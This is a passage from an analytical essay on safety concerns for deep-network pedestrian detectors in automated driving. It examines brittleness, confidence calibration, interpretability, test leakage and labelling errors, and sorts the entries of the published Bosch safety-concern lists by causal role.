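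The intervention test favours Burton's placement. A trained network's brittleness is a feature of its behaviour, so nobody can reduce it without changing that behaviour. It is a standing weakness, and it becomes a functional insufficiency when it can contribute to a hazard. On a more charitable reading of the Bosch lists, "brittleness" refers to deep networks in general. A team that chooses a deep network over hand-written rules takes on this tendency, and that choice causes the particular detector's weaknesses. But then the entry should name the choice of technology as the cause.

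*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) separates adversarial errors from generalisation errors and distributional errors. It notes that engineering guidelines treat natural disturbances as safety hazards and deliberate ones as security hazards. A company that follows this division would assign rain on the lens and a patch on the sign to different departments, though both Bosch lists put them under one heading.

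### Does "it is brittle" explain anything?

Suppose an accident report states that the car drove past the stop sign because its detector is brittle. A critic could object that this does not explain the accident.

1. An explanation has to name something other than the event it explains.
2. To call a detector brittle is to state that its output can change greatly after changes that leave the meaning of the scene intact.
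3. Missing a stop sign because of a patch is a case of exactly that.
4. The engineers call the detector brittle only because they have seen it fail in such cases.

The report would then say only that the detector fails on such changes because it fails on such changes. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in 1673 through a medical student who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

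The critic is right if the patched sign is the only evidence, but the fourth premise is often false. If the engineers measured the detector's adversarial robustness at 5% before release, they had grounds for calling it brittle that did not depend on the accident. The second premise is true, but the critic underestimates its importance. A tendency covers inputs that nobody has tried yet, so calling the detector brittle predicts further failures, for instance on a yield sign with a similar patch. It also rules out other explanations of the accident, such as a tree in front of the sign or a broken camera.

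How broadly these predictions apply depends on the wording. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare networks for other types, and they found that robustness to corruptions is distinct from robustness to slight perturbations. A detector's weakness to blur may therefore be poor evidence of a weakness to patches. Engineers can test a prediction based on "brittle to printed patches on signs", but "brittle" on its own implies more than the evidence can support.

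The first premise is reasonable, and the best way to satisfy it is to find out what makes the network brittle. Opium does have a sleep-inducing power, and chemists later identified the substance responsible. If engineers can describe the cause of brittleness without mentioning failures, then "it failed because it is brittle" is short for a longer, non-circular explanation.

### Which causes have experimental support

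Some explanations of brittleness concern the features a network learns. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks learn patterns that help predict the correct class but that people cannot see and tiny changes can destroy. In their best-known experiment, they altered images so that a network mistook them for another class, gave them that wrong label, and trained a new network on them. The new network did well on ordinary images, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

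Robert Geirhos and colleagues made another well-known proposal, that convolutional networks (the standard type for images at the time) rely on texture where people rely on shape. They had tested networks and people on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this, because the texture in those pictures filled the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage. Burgert's group instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the images into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

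Their most useful result about causes is that a second ResNet-50, with the same architecture but a modern training procedure, kept 62% on the shuffled images. This is close to an ideal intervention test, and it shows that the training procedure matters. It doesn't rule out the architecture as a cause, because some other network families remained heavily dependent on local shape. Shuffling squares is also an extreme change that arguably doesn't preserve the image's meaning. But earlier evidence from more ordinary damage also suggests that training matters. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reported significant gains on both of Hendrycks and Dietterich's test sets from a different training method.

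A newer proposal attributes brittleness to superposition. A layer with *m* numbers can represent more than *m* features if the features share directions, but they then interfere with each other. Suppose the feature "pedestrian" overlaps by 0.1 with each of fifty unrelated features. On ordinary images only a few of these are active, so the interference is negligible. An attacker who shifts all fifty by 0.2 in the right direction changes the reading for "pedestrian" by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, which may be enough to make the network miss the person.

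Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea in small artificial networks, where they could control the amount of superposition. When each class had its own direction, all 1,000 attacks failed. As they put more classes into the same space, the networks became steadily more vulnerable. They also calculated the best attack from the network's weights alone. A standard search procedure found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and random directions give 0. This answers the circularity objection, because they could predict from the weights how a network would fail before anyone had made it fail.

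The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues forced image classifiers with ten classes through a bottleneck of two numbers. The overlaps between the classes predicted the pattern of the attacks well, with a correlation of 0.89, but these classifiers were only 59% accurate. With a bottleneck of ten numbers, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong regularisation, a common way of keeping a network's weights small, raised the correlation again without any bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but do not claim it is necessary.

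Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of training against attacks, because nobody has a method for directly changing superposition in a network of that size. They found signs of less superposition in the more robust versions. That fits their view, but it does not show that superposition causes the brittleness, because the experiment changed robustness and only observed superposition. The work also concerns attacks, and an explanation of why a designed pattern fools a network may not explain why a detector loses a person in the rain.

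The most direct evidence on training data comes from Paul and colleagues' experiment with a retrained YOLOv5, the only one of these experiments on causes that used an object detector. However, their cameras were stationary and recorded nobody crossing the road.

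## Missing properties: reliable confidence, interpretability and sound tests

Brittleness describes how a detector behaves, but other entries in the lists name something that the detector or its engineers lack, such as reliable confidence scores, an understanding of how the network reaches its results, or test images that the network has not already seen. The wording alone doesn't set these entries apart, because engineers can phrase any weakness as a lack, as Sämann and colleagues did with robustness. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the network would draw different boxes if engineers supplied what is missing. Making the detector more robust would change the boxes, whereas correcting its confidence scores would change only the numbers beside them, and understanding how it works would not change its output at all.

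The lack of a property can cause harm even when it doesn't change the boxes. The car may lack a safeguard against an error, as when an unreliable confidence score keeps it from checking a doubtful box against the radar. The manufacturer may also release the car without knowing about its weakness at dusk because a flawed test missed it.

### What a score of 0.9 should mean

A network is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration for a classifier, which gives each image a label *Ŷ* and a confidence *P̂*. If *Y* is the correct label, the condition is

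Pr(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p* for every *p* between 0 and 1.

If the pedestrian detector's confidence is reliable, 90% of the boxes it scores at 0.9 contain a person. Checking this requires a rule for when a box is correct. Mahin and colleagues count a box as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the hand-drawn box is more than 0.5. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

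Suppose the detector draws 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, and 70 of them are correct. The gap is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20, and the detector is overconfident. To get one figure for a whole test, engineers sort the boxes into bins by score and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of boxes. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of boxes in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of boxes, accₘ is the share of boxes in the bin that are correct and confₘ is the bin's average score. If the same test also produced 300 boxes with a score of 0.4, 120 of them correct, their gap is zero and the ECE is 100/400 × 0.20 = 0.05. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also consider the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.20.

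The ECE depends heavily on the number of bins, as Willers and colleagues warn. Suppose 50 boxes score 0.6 and 40 of them are correct, while another 50 score 0.9 and 35 are correct. If the two groups are in separate bins, the gap between the average score and the share of correct boxes is 0.20 in each, so the ECE is 0.20. If they are in one bin, the average score and the share of correct boxes are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero.

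Many low-scoring boxes can hide a problem in the same way. Suppose 9,000 boxes have an average score of 0.02 and 1% are correct, while another 1,000 have an average score of 0.9 and 70% are correct. The ECE is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, which looks excellent, but the detector is badly overconfident about the boxes on which the car would act.

The formula also leaves out people the detector misses, so a detector could miss half of all pedestrians and still be perfectly calibrated. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a missed object has no confidence score, so engineers have to treat it separately.

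### Same boxes, worse decisions

Engineers can fix calibration without changing the rest of the network. In temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw score by a constant *T* before converting it to a probability. A raw score of 2.2 corresponds to a confidence of 0.90. Dividing it by *T* = 2.6 gives 0.85, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.70, the correct value in the example. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling does not affect a classifier's accuracy.

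Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, report results that amount to an intervention test on detectors. They used nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes from several cities, and two 3D object detectors. One, PETR, works from camera images, and the other processes lidar data with a component called SECOND. One of the repairs they tried was isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence score with a value based on how often boxes with similar scores were correct. Applying it separately to each class of object made the camera detector's scores much more reliable, cutting calibration error from 8.6% to 3.0%, but left its ability to find objects almost unchanged, with mean average precision going from 38.25 to 38.26.

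A detector's calibration can also improve while it misses more objects. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m found 55% of persons by day and only 36% at night, but its calibration error fell from 0.021 to 0.014. Someone who looked only at the calibration error would have thought the detector worked slightly better at night.

Poor calibration can therefore disable the parts of the car that rely on the detector's scores, even when the detector finds the pedestrian. Suppose the braking function ignores boxes with a score below 0.2, checks boxes between 0.2 and 0.7 against the radar, and brakes for anything higher. At dusk, the detector draws a box around the man in the dark coat and gives it a score of 0.15. At that time of day, 60% of the boxes with that score contain a person, so a calibrated score would have been 0.6, and the car would have checked the radar and braked. With a score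 of 0.15, it drives on, although the box was in the right place.

Willers and colleagues have such fallbacks in mind when they list unreliable confidence as a concern. They mention giving more weight to other sensors, performing an emergency manoeuvre and handing over to the driver. They concede that confidence information may not help with the perception task itself, but call it a "vital enabler" of the safety argument.

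However, these fallbacks protect the man only if the detector draws a box for him. Guo and colleagues suggest that a car should rely more on other sensors when its network cannot confidently predict the presence or absence of an obstruction. Absence is much harder, because a detector scores boxes, not empty stretches of road. According to the 2025 review of calibration metrics, there is no obvious way to define calibration for non-objects, or to count them in an empty image. A safety case that claims "reliable confidence" because of a low ECE therefore provides little evidence about missed pedestrians, the error that matters most for emergency braking.

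Burton's table for a pedestrian detector instead lists unreliable confidence as an insufficiency that leads to incorrect classification, with temperature scaling as the remedy. But temperature scaling does not change the predicted class, so it cannot prevent an incorrect classification. The row makes sense only if a later step rejects classifications with low scores, and it lists no measure for use during operation.

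### Where bad scores come from

Other entries in the lists name some of the causes of unreliable confidence, including the training process. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an old network with five layers, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but substantially overconfident. Calibration got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training), or reduced weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

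Guo and colleagues suggest that networks become overconfident because, once they classify almost all their training images correctly, they can reduce their training loss further by becoming more confident. In one run, this made the network's probabilities worse while its error on test images fell from 29% to 27%. A team that selects networks by accuracy alone may therefore choose an overconfident one. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality, but they varied one setting at a time, which comes close to an intervention test. Their networks were image classifiers from 2017, so the results are little evidence of how badly a current detector is calibrated.

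Distributional shift is another cause. The table gives the calibration error of detectors in familiar conditions and after a shift. The figures for YOLO11m, Faster R-CNN and DETR come from the bad-weather and night tests by Mahin and colleagues. The figures for PETR and SECOND come from Beemelmanns and colleagues, who artificially corrupted the nuScenes test data in ten ways, at three levels of severity. The two studies measured the error differently, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

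| Detector | Familiar conditions | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 2.1% | 1.4–1.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2% | 23.7–28.4% |
| DETR | 43.8% | 53.1–57.9% |
| PETR (camera) | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| PETR, recalibrated for each class | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| SECOND (lidar) | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| SECOND, recalibrated for each class | 1.9% | 7.1% |

The evidence from Beemelmanns and colleagues is stronger because, unlike Mahin's group, they compared the same scenes with and without damage. Shift made the scores worse in every row except YOLO11m's, where the low error may partly reflect the number of faint boxes. Recalibration did not hold up well either, since the recalibrated lidar detector's error almost quadrupled. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that recalibrated detectors end up close to uncalibrated ones when the data are damaged. This is fair for the camera detector when a single correction covers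 all classes (12.0% against 13.0%), but too pessimistic when each class has its own correction.

Their own method also measures how similar each detected object is to the training data and adjusts the scores accordingly. It reduced the error on damaged data only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.2% for the camera detector. It helped more when they trained and calibrated the detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore, reducing the error from 5.1% to 3.6%.

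Shift can also harm both a detector's calibration and its detection performance, and repairing one leaves the other damaged. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on artificially foggy street scenes in which isotonic regression improved the confidence scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that move from one domain to another, calibration can deteriorate even when engineers have successfully aligned the network's internal features across the two domains.

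### Interpretability and fault analysis

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a network turns pixels into bounding boxes. Without an explanation, engineers cannot easily find out why the detector missed the man in the dark coat, though an explanation would not have made it find him.

In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an unwanted event, such as "the car does not brake for a person", and look for its possible causes. Perhaps the brakes failed, the braking function made a wrong decision, or the detector drew no box. They then break each possibility down further until they reach events that they can prevent or whose probability they know. In hand-written software, they can trace "no box" to a particular rule, such as one that ignores objects below a certain contrast, but in a deep network they can't break it down any further. Willers and colleagues describe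 the same problem with common cause analysis, which looks for a single cause that could disable several parts of a system at once. If two networks are supposed to back each other up, engineers want to know whether both depend on the same visual feature, but they usually can't tell.

Without this understanding, Abrecht and colleagues write, engineers are left mostly with statistical tests of a black box. Such tests need a lot of data when the permitted failure rate is low. If a detector finds every one of *n* independently chosen pedestrians, engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100,000, they would have to test it on about 300,000 pedestrians without a miss, and start again whenever they retrained the network. Burton writes more generally that a lower target failure rate requires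 a more exact estimate, and that understanding the causes and distribution of errors increases confidence in that estimate.

Willers and colleagues' definition of a safety concern can include missing properties, because its second half covers black-box characteristics that make safety hard to assess. Burton separates such obstacles from causes by placing them outside his causal chain as "exacerbating factors", which reduce the effectiveness of safety measures. One of his examples is a lack of explainability, because it limits both the causal analysis and the techniques that correct a network's output during operation.

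Burton's category is wider because it covers anything that weakens a safety measure, while the second half of the other definition covers only obstacles to assessment. Another of his examples is a shortage of the training data engineers would need to counteract a bias, which is unrelated to black boxes. Unreliable confidence would also fit his category well, because it weakens the fallbacks that depend on it, yet he lists it as an insufficiency. His category is better for interpretability because it does not treat a limit on the engineers' knowledge as the first step in a causal chain that ends in a collision.

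Methods that explain a network's behaviour can also be wrong. Willers and colleagues mention heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. They add that engineers would have to show that such methods are trustworthy, which is difficult. A misleading heat map could be worse than none if it leads a team to believe that the detector relies on people in the image when it actually relies on pavements.

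### Can an absence be a cause?

A lack of interpretability may seem to cause harm. If the engineers had understood the detector, they would have noticed its weakness at dusk and corrected it, and the man would have been safe. People often name an absence as a cause. If a gardener fails to water the plants and they die, most people would say that his failure killed them.

Philosophers disagree about whether absences can be causes. On David Lewis's account, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, and he accepted that absences can be causes too. But the plants would also have lived if the neighbours had watered them, so the neighbours' failure to do so seems to be a cause as well, as does everyone else's. Helen Beebee concluded in 2004 that absences are not causes, although they can help to explain why something happened. Jonathan Schaffer rejected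 this view the same year because many ordinary causes work through absences. For example, few people would deny that a bullet through the heart causes death, though it kills by depriving the brain of oxygen.

Ned Hall's proposal, also from 2004, is the most useful one here. He held that the word "cause" covers two relations. In production, one event brings about another through a connected series of steps. In dependence, the second event would not have happened without the first. For example, light from the street reaches the camera, the network processes the pixels and draws no box, and the car drives on. Nobody's lack of understanding is one of these productive steps, but the collision may still depend on it.

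The intervention test is a test of dependence, so even paying for night shifts passes it, and understanding the detector might too, since it could eventually lead to a better one. Once night images are in the training set, training changes the weights even if nobody suspected a problem at dusk, whereas an explanation changes them only if it reveals a weakness and somebody acts on it. If understanding counts as a cause because it might lead to a better detector, then so do an extra test drive, a second reviewer and another month before release, and the engineers face the same problem as the neighbours.

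In 2005, Sarah McGrath suggested solving this by counting an omission as a cause only if the missing thing would normally have prevented the outcome, where "normally" includes what people are supposed to do. The gardener's failure to water the plants therefore counts, but the neighbours' failure does not, because only the gardener was supposed to water them. Suppose the safety case states that the car checks doubtful boxes against the radar. If a bad score stops the check and the car hits the man, the missing check is a cause of the collision. The lack of a complete explanation of the deep network would not count, because nobody can yet provide one and so no safety case promises it. This makes the answer depend on standards that a committee could rewrite, which is odd in a theory of causes. It is less troubling for engineers, who have to know which safeguards they are responsible for anyway.

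The objection is therefore partly right, depending on which effect engineers are asking about. Reliable confidence can determine whether the vehicle brakes, so its absence can cause hazardous behaviour even though it does not cause the detector to miss anyone. Interpretability first affects what the engineers know.

### Tests that mislead

An evidence defect is a flaw in tests or understanding that distorts what engineers know about the network without changing the network. One example is leakage, in which information about the test images reaches the training process. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, and 300 of them appear in frames almost identical to training images. The detector misses 1% of these and 8% of the rest, so the measured miss rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 8% = 5.9%. If the engineers remove the duplicates from the test set, the measured rate rises to 8%, although the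 detector has not changed. Leakage distorts measured calibration in the same way, because engineers calculate it from test images too.

Keeping neighbouring video frames together is not enough to prevent this. Abrecht and colleagues point out that images from the same part of a city may also be too alike. They cite the Cityscapes data set, in which each city appears in only one subset.

Leakage can also happen without any shared images, if developers use the same test set repeatedly. Suppose they train 20 versions of a detector that all have a true miss rate of 8%, and test each on 1,000 pedestrians. By chance alone, the measured miss rates will vary with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would have a measured miss rate of about 6.4%. Developers who choose that version have not chosen a worse detector, because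 all 20 are equally good, but they will underestimate its miss rate. This fits earlier research, cited by Abrecht and colleagues, which found that repeated testing can make a model's measured performance unreliable without necessarily leading developers to choose the wrong model.

Leakage is a flaw in the evidence, but it can affect the network too, though only through the developers' decision to stop training. Willers and colleagues describe how developers continue training until a network meets its performance goals on the test set. If leakage inflates the score, they stop too early.

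Metrics that ignore safety are more likely to lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a test contains 900 distant pedestrians and 100 who are close enough to matter for emergency braking. Detector A misses 90 of the distant pedestrians and one of the near ones, while detector B misses 20 distant and 10 near ones. The overall miss rate is 9.1% for A and 3.0% for B, so B looks better, but it misses ten times as many of the pedestrians who matter. A manufacturer that compares only overall miss rates could therefore put the worse detector for emergency braking in its cars.

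Willers and colleagues mainly worry about the opposite error, that counting harmless misses makes a network look less safe than it is. Both errors can happen. Abrecht and colleagues warn that many easy examples, such as large people in full view, can hide failures in difficult cases.

Bad labels spoil both training and tests, and the two effects can hide each other. Suppose again that the people who drew the boxes overlooked pedestrians behind parked cars, in both the training set and the test set. The detector therefore learned to ignore such people. The test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 are unlabelled. The detector misses 80 of these 100 and 45 of the other 900, so its true miss rate is 12.5%. The test covers only the 900 labelled pedestrians and gives a miss rate of 5%. It also counts the 20 unlabelled pedestrians that the detector found as false alarms.

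If the engineers correct only the training labels and retrain, the new detector might find 85 of the 100 hidden pedestrians. The test would then report 85 false alarms instead of 20, and a team that trusted it could reject the safer detector.

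## Sorting the entries of the published lists

The two Bosch lists each have a single entry for labelling quality, although bad labels spoil both training and tests. Whether both effects count as safety concerns depends on the definition, and the published definitions differ.

### Definitions and the lists they belong to

Willers and colleagues define a concern as either a direct cause of a functional insufficiency or a black-box-like characteristic that makes safety hard to assess. Most of their nine entries fit one of these categories. For example, development data that differ from the real street are a cause, and incomprehensible behaviour is a black-box characteristic.

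Inadequate separation of test and training data fits neither half. Near-identical frames in both sets don't make the detector miss anyone. They aren't a black-box characteristic either, because they would also inflate the score of a readable, hand-written program. The entry on metrics has the same problem, since a standard average would be just as misleading for a transparent detector. Both entries fit only the looser opening words of the definition, "underlying issues which may negatively affect the safety of a system", which would cover almost anything.

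Abrecht and colleagues dropped the second half of the definition and define a safety concern as a source of a functional insufficiency in the network. This works well for the unseen stop sign, where the source is the lack of similar signs in training. However, it fits their own group on analysis and evaluation poorly. They object to average metrics because insufficiencies may stay hidden, but an insufficiency has to exist before a metric can hide it, so the metric isn't its source. They also kept incomprehensibility because it limits the safety argumentation, which is the criterion they had dropped from the definition.

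A bad metric is not a source of a detector's weakness, even if it leads a manufacturer to release the worse of two detectors, because the metric did not create that weakness. If "source" covered everything that influences the manufacturer's choice, it would also cover the launch date and the development budget.

In 2023, Schnitzer and colleagues defined AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's inability to uphold its intended functionality. Their 24 entries include incorrect labels, poisoned training data and unrepresentative samples, which fit this definition, but also "unreliability in corner cases", which does not. They count a misclassification as a violation of a classifier's intended functionality, so a tendency to misclassify unusual inputs is an example of that inability rather than a cause of it.

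"Lack of robustness" also describes a symptom. They write that a great variation in the output after a small change in the input "indicates unreliable outputs". In their power-grid example, they suggest retraining the fault detector on augmented data if it proves too sensitive to noise, so the engineers would change an earlier step, the training set. "Lack of explainability" is on the list because it can keep developers from noticing existing shortcomings in the data or the model.

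A year later, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) adopted the broader wording of 2020, defining concerns as AI-specific "underlying issues" that may harm safety. Its first examples are lack of robustness, lack of explainability and poor design choices, which all fit easily. The definition now matches the list, but it has lost most of its use because "AI-specific" is the only remaining word that excludes much.

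*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Schwalbe, Sicking and colleagues, 2021) treats safety concerns as a result in its abstract, where networks have shortcomings such as insufficient interpretability, and systems that use them are therefore likely to "suffer from safety concerns". This reverses the cause and effect in the revised Bosch list, even though Abrecht and Woehrle, two of the four people behind that list, also worked on this survey. The reversal may only be loose wording in the abstract.

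Shorter lists have the same mixture. Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu, in *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods*, set out to categorise faults and underlying causes, and their nine entries include black-box behaviour alongside noisy data and defective hardware.

### Fourteen entries by causal role

The table sorts the entries in Abrecht and colleagues' list by causal role. They do not assign causal roles themselves and might dispute some of those given here. An entry has more than one role only where their description covers more than one.

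| Concern | Group by origin | Causal role | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | Open world | Cause | Engineers can't ask for images of things they haven't thought of, so the training data may lack them. |
| Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | Open world | Cause | Adding the missing scenes and retraining produces different weights. |
| Distributional shift over time | Open world | Cause | The weights stay the same, but the detector may meet difficult scenes more often. |
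| Leakage in the development cycle | Data | Evidence defect | Removing duplicates from the test set changes the score, not the network. |
| Insufficient labelling quality | Data | Cause and evidence defect | Wrong boxes can affect both the training and the test. |
| Susceptibility to (data) biases | Data | Cause | The mix of people in the training images affects whom the detector finds. |
| Domain mismatch | Data | Cause and evidence defect | Images from the wrong camera can spoil the training or the forecast of field performance. |
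| Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | DNN | Cause | A different training objective produces a different network. |
| Uncertainty quantification challenges | DNN | Missing property | Recalibration changes the scores and leaves the boxes where they are. |
| Brittleness | DNN | Standing weakness and symptom | The tendency lasts between errors, and the entry also covers flicker, which reveals it. |
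| Incomprehensibility | DNN | Evidence defect | An explanation would change what the engineers know, but none of the boxes. |
| Misalignment of intention, specification, and implementation | Evaluation | Cause, standing weakness and evidence defect | The entry covers gaps in the requirements, the network and the tests. |
| Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Evaluation | Evidence defect | A better metric would rank the same networks differently. |
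| Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Evaluation | Cause, standing weakness and evidence defect | Rare scenes are scarce in training, sometimes hard to recognise and mostly untested. |

Nine of the fourteen entries are causes, at least in part. The other five are leakage, uncertainty quantification, brittleness, incomprehensibility and safety-agnostic evaluation. On a strict reading of "source of a functional insufficiency", those five should not be on the list.

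The table separates limited specifiability from incomprehensibility, although both are limits on what engineers can know. Limited specifiability is ignorance of the world before training, and it changes the network by shaping the training data, whereas ignorance of the network itself comes after training and does not change it. Burton makes the same distinction, counting insufficient knowledge about the input domain among the causes but leaving lack of explainability out of the causal chain.

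### Origin against role

Only the open-world group is uniform, since all three of its entries are causes. The four entries under DNN characteristics each have a different role. Causes appear in all four groups, and evidence defects appear in every group except the open world.

Grouping by origin is still reasonable, because it has a different purpose. Abrecht and colleagues want each team in a company to find the concerns it can deal with. A data engineer, for example, has to prevent both leakage and bias, although leakage distorts the score and bias distorts the network.

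But the grouping doesn't always follow origin. The entry on rare cases is in the evaluation group, although rare cases come from the open world and the description of the coverage entry already discusses the long tail. Slow predictions are in the same group because engineers have to measure inference time on the car's hardware, but a network is slow because of its size, its architecture and the computer that runs it. This last group seems to combine ways an evaluation can go wrong with problems that engineers need an evaluation to discover.

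Sorting by causal role has a limitation too, because it doesn't record whether anybody can intervene. Shift over time and domain mismatch are both causes, and drift detection may help with both, but Abrecht and colleagues deliberately kept them separate. A manufacturer can choose its camera but can't stop the street from changing.

Abrecht and colleagues do object to another kind of mixing, between problems and solutions. Dan Hendrycks and others had published a list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety under four headings, including robustness and monitoring. Abrecht and colleagues point out that robustness is a problem and monitoring is a solution. They keep solutions off their own list because one solution can address several problems. The problems on the list are related in much the same way, since one gap in the data can cause several weaknesses and one weakness can have several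 causes.

### Labels, rare cases and misalignment

*Labelling quality.* Inaccurate labels can harm a network during training and distort its test results. The 2024 paper by Schnitzer and colleagues contains an intervention test for the first effect. In its example, a driverless regional train uses a network to mark the track in each camera image. Engineers train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately inaccurate ones, then test both on the same independent images with accurate labels. The difference in performance has to stay below a threshold. This test can't measure the second effect, because the test labels are always accurate.

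Engineers have to vary the training labels and the test labels separately to see both effects. In the earlier example, the people who drew the boxes overlooked 100 of 1,000 pedestrians, all behind parked cars. The table gives the measured miss rates, assuming retraining changes the results only for those 100.

| | Faulty test labels | Correct test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty training labels | 5.0% | 12.5% |
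| Corrected training labels | 5.0% | 6.0% |

The first row compares the same network across both columns, so the 7.5-point difference is an evidence defect. The right-hand column uses the same test for both rows, so the 6.5-point difference is damage to the network. The repair has no visible effect in the left-hand column. A team that files all this under "labelling quality" combines two problems of different sizes in one entry.

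Schnitzer and colleagues add that networks can learn well despite random labelling errors, whereas systematic errors are more likely to teach them a wrong pattern. An example of a systematic error is failing to label anyone behind a parked car. They call the exact effect of wrong labels an open problem, which is a good reason to measure it for each network.

*Rare cases.* Suppose test cars encounter someone pushing a wardrobe across the street on a trolley once every 100,000 kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of such people, the team would need about 300 encounters without a miss, which would take about 30 million kilometres of driving. The team will therefore stage the encounters.

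If the detector finds the woman in all 300 staged scenes, the team now knows how it handles them, and there was probably no serious weakness. Abrecht and colleagues note that a rare case need not be a difficult one. If the detector misses her in 90 scenes, the team also knows how it handles them, but has found a weakness that is still in the network. Training on more staged images may reduce the misses, which would confirm that the lack of such images was a cause. If the wardrobe hides everything except her shoes, more images may not help, because a heavily hidden pedestrian may be impossible to recognise from camera images alone.

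The entry's title refers only to the team's ignorance. Taken literally, "unknown predictions" stop being a concern once the team knows that the detector misses a person 30% of the time.

Staging also has two limits, which Willers and colleagues describe. Staged scenes are not a random sample of street scenes, so adding them to the ordinary test set can distort the estimate of general performance. Engineers also choose rare scenes by what they mean to people, while the network responds to pixels. The network may process a wardrobe on a trolley much like a delivery van, and an ordinary man in front of an unusual wall may be the more unusual input.

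*Misalignment.* Abrecht and colleagues take this idea from Stellet and others, who picture the required, specified and implemented behaviour of a system as three circles that only partly overlap. For example, a specification that omits scooter riders falls short of the required behaviour, and a detector that misses people in dark coats, although the specification includes them, falls short of the specified behaviour.

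These gaps are the two kinds of functional insufficiency in ISO 21448 if they can contribute to hazardous behaviour. To that extent, the entry lists insufficiencies as a source of insufficiencies. It also contains a real cause, because a requirement that omits scooters can leave the training set without them. The entry contains an evidence defect as well, since Abrecht and colleagues add that testing also relies on data and can't uncover every undesirable property.

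They concede that intention and requirements arguably belong to systems engineering and so fall outside the scope of a list about neural networks. They included the entry to stress that systems, safety and machine-learning engineers have to work together. That is a sensible reason to put it on a checklist, but it gives little indication of where the entry belongs in the causal chain.

### Causal links between the entries

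The descriptions in the revised Bosch list often refer to one another, and many of these references amount to causal claims. The first cause is limited specifiability. Nobody can describe the street completely, so the data cover it incompletely and the specification departs from what the developers intended. This misalignment then affects the labels, because people draw the boxes according to instructions that other people wrote. Schnitzer and colleagues give a railway example in which one person might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track.

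Uneven coverage biases the data, and domain mismatch can add more bias. Together with wrong labels and design choices, these biases give the network particular weaknesses, such as brittleness. Design choices can also replace one weakness with another. Abrecht and colleagues mention that adversarial training, which prepares a network for attacks, may reduce its performance on normal data or its robustness to some corruptions. After release, shifts in the input data over time expose the weaknesses more often and make the network's confidence scores less reliable.

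Other arrows lead to what the engineers believe. Because the network is incomprehensible, they rely mostly on statistical tests, so leakage, bad test labels and average metrics mislead them more than they would with a component that they could also check line by line. The test results also influence which images the team collects next, so an arrow leads from defects in the evidence back to the data, but only through someone's decision.

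A single problem can appear in many entries. Abrecht and colleagues mention that wheelchair users are rarer than walking pedestrians. Suppose the description of the ODD mentions pedestrians but not wheelchairs, so the recording team doesn't look for wheelchair users and the training images contain very few. The test set has 1,000 people, five of them in wheelchairs. The detector misses three of the five and 30 of the other 995. Its overall miss rate is 3.3%, close to the 3.0% for people without wheelchairs, so nobody investigates further.

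Limited specifiability, insufficient coverage, data bias, safety-agnostic evaluation and unknown predictions for rare cases all apply to the example of a detector that misses most wheelchair users. The weakness itself has no entry. It isn't brittleness, because the detector fails on clear, undisturbed images. At most it comes under unknown predictions for rare cases, but that title refers to what the engineers don't know, not to the detector's failure.

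### A list of missing properties only

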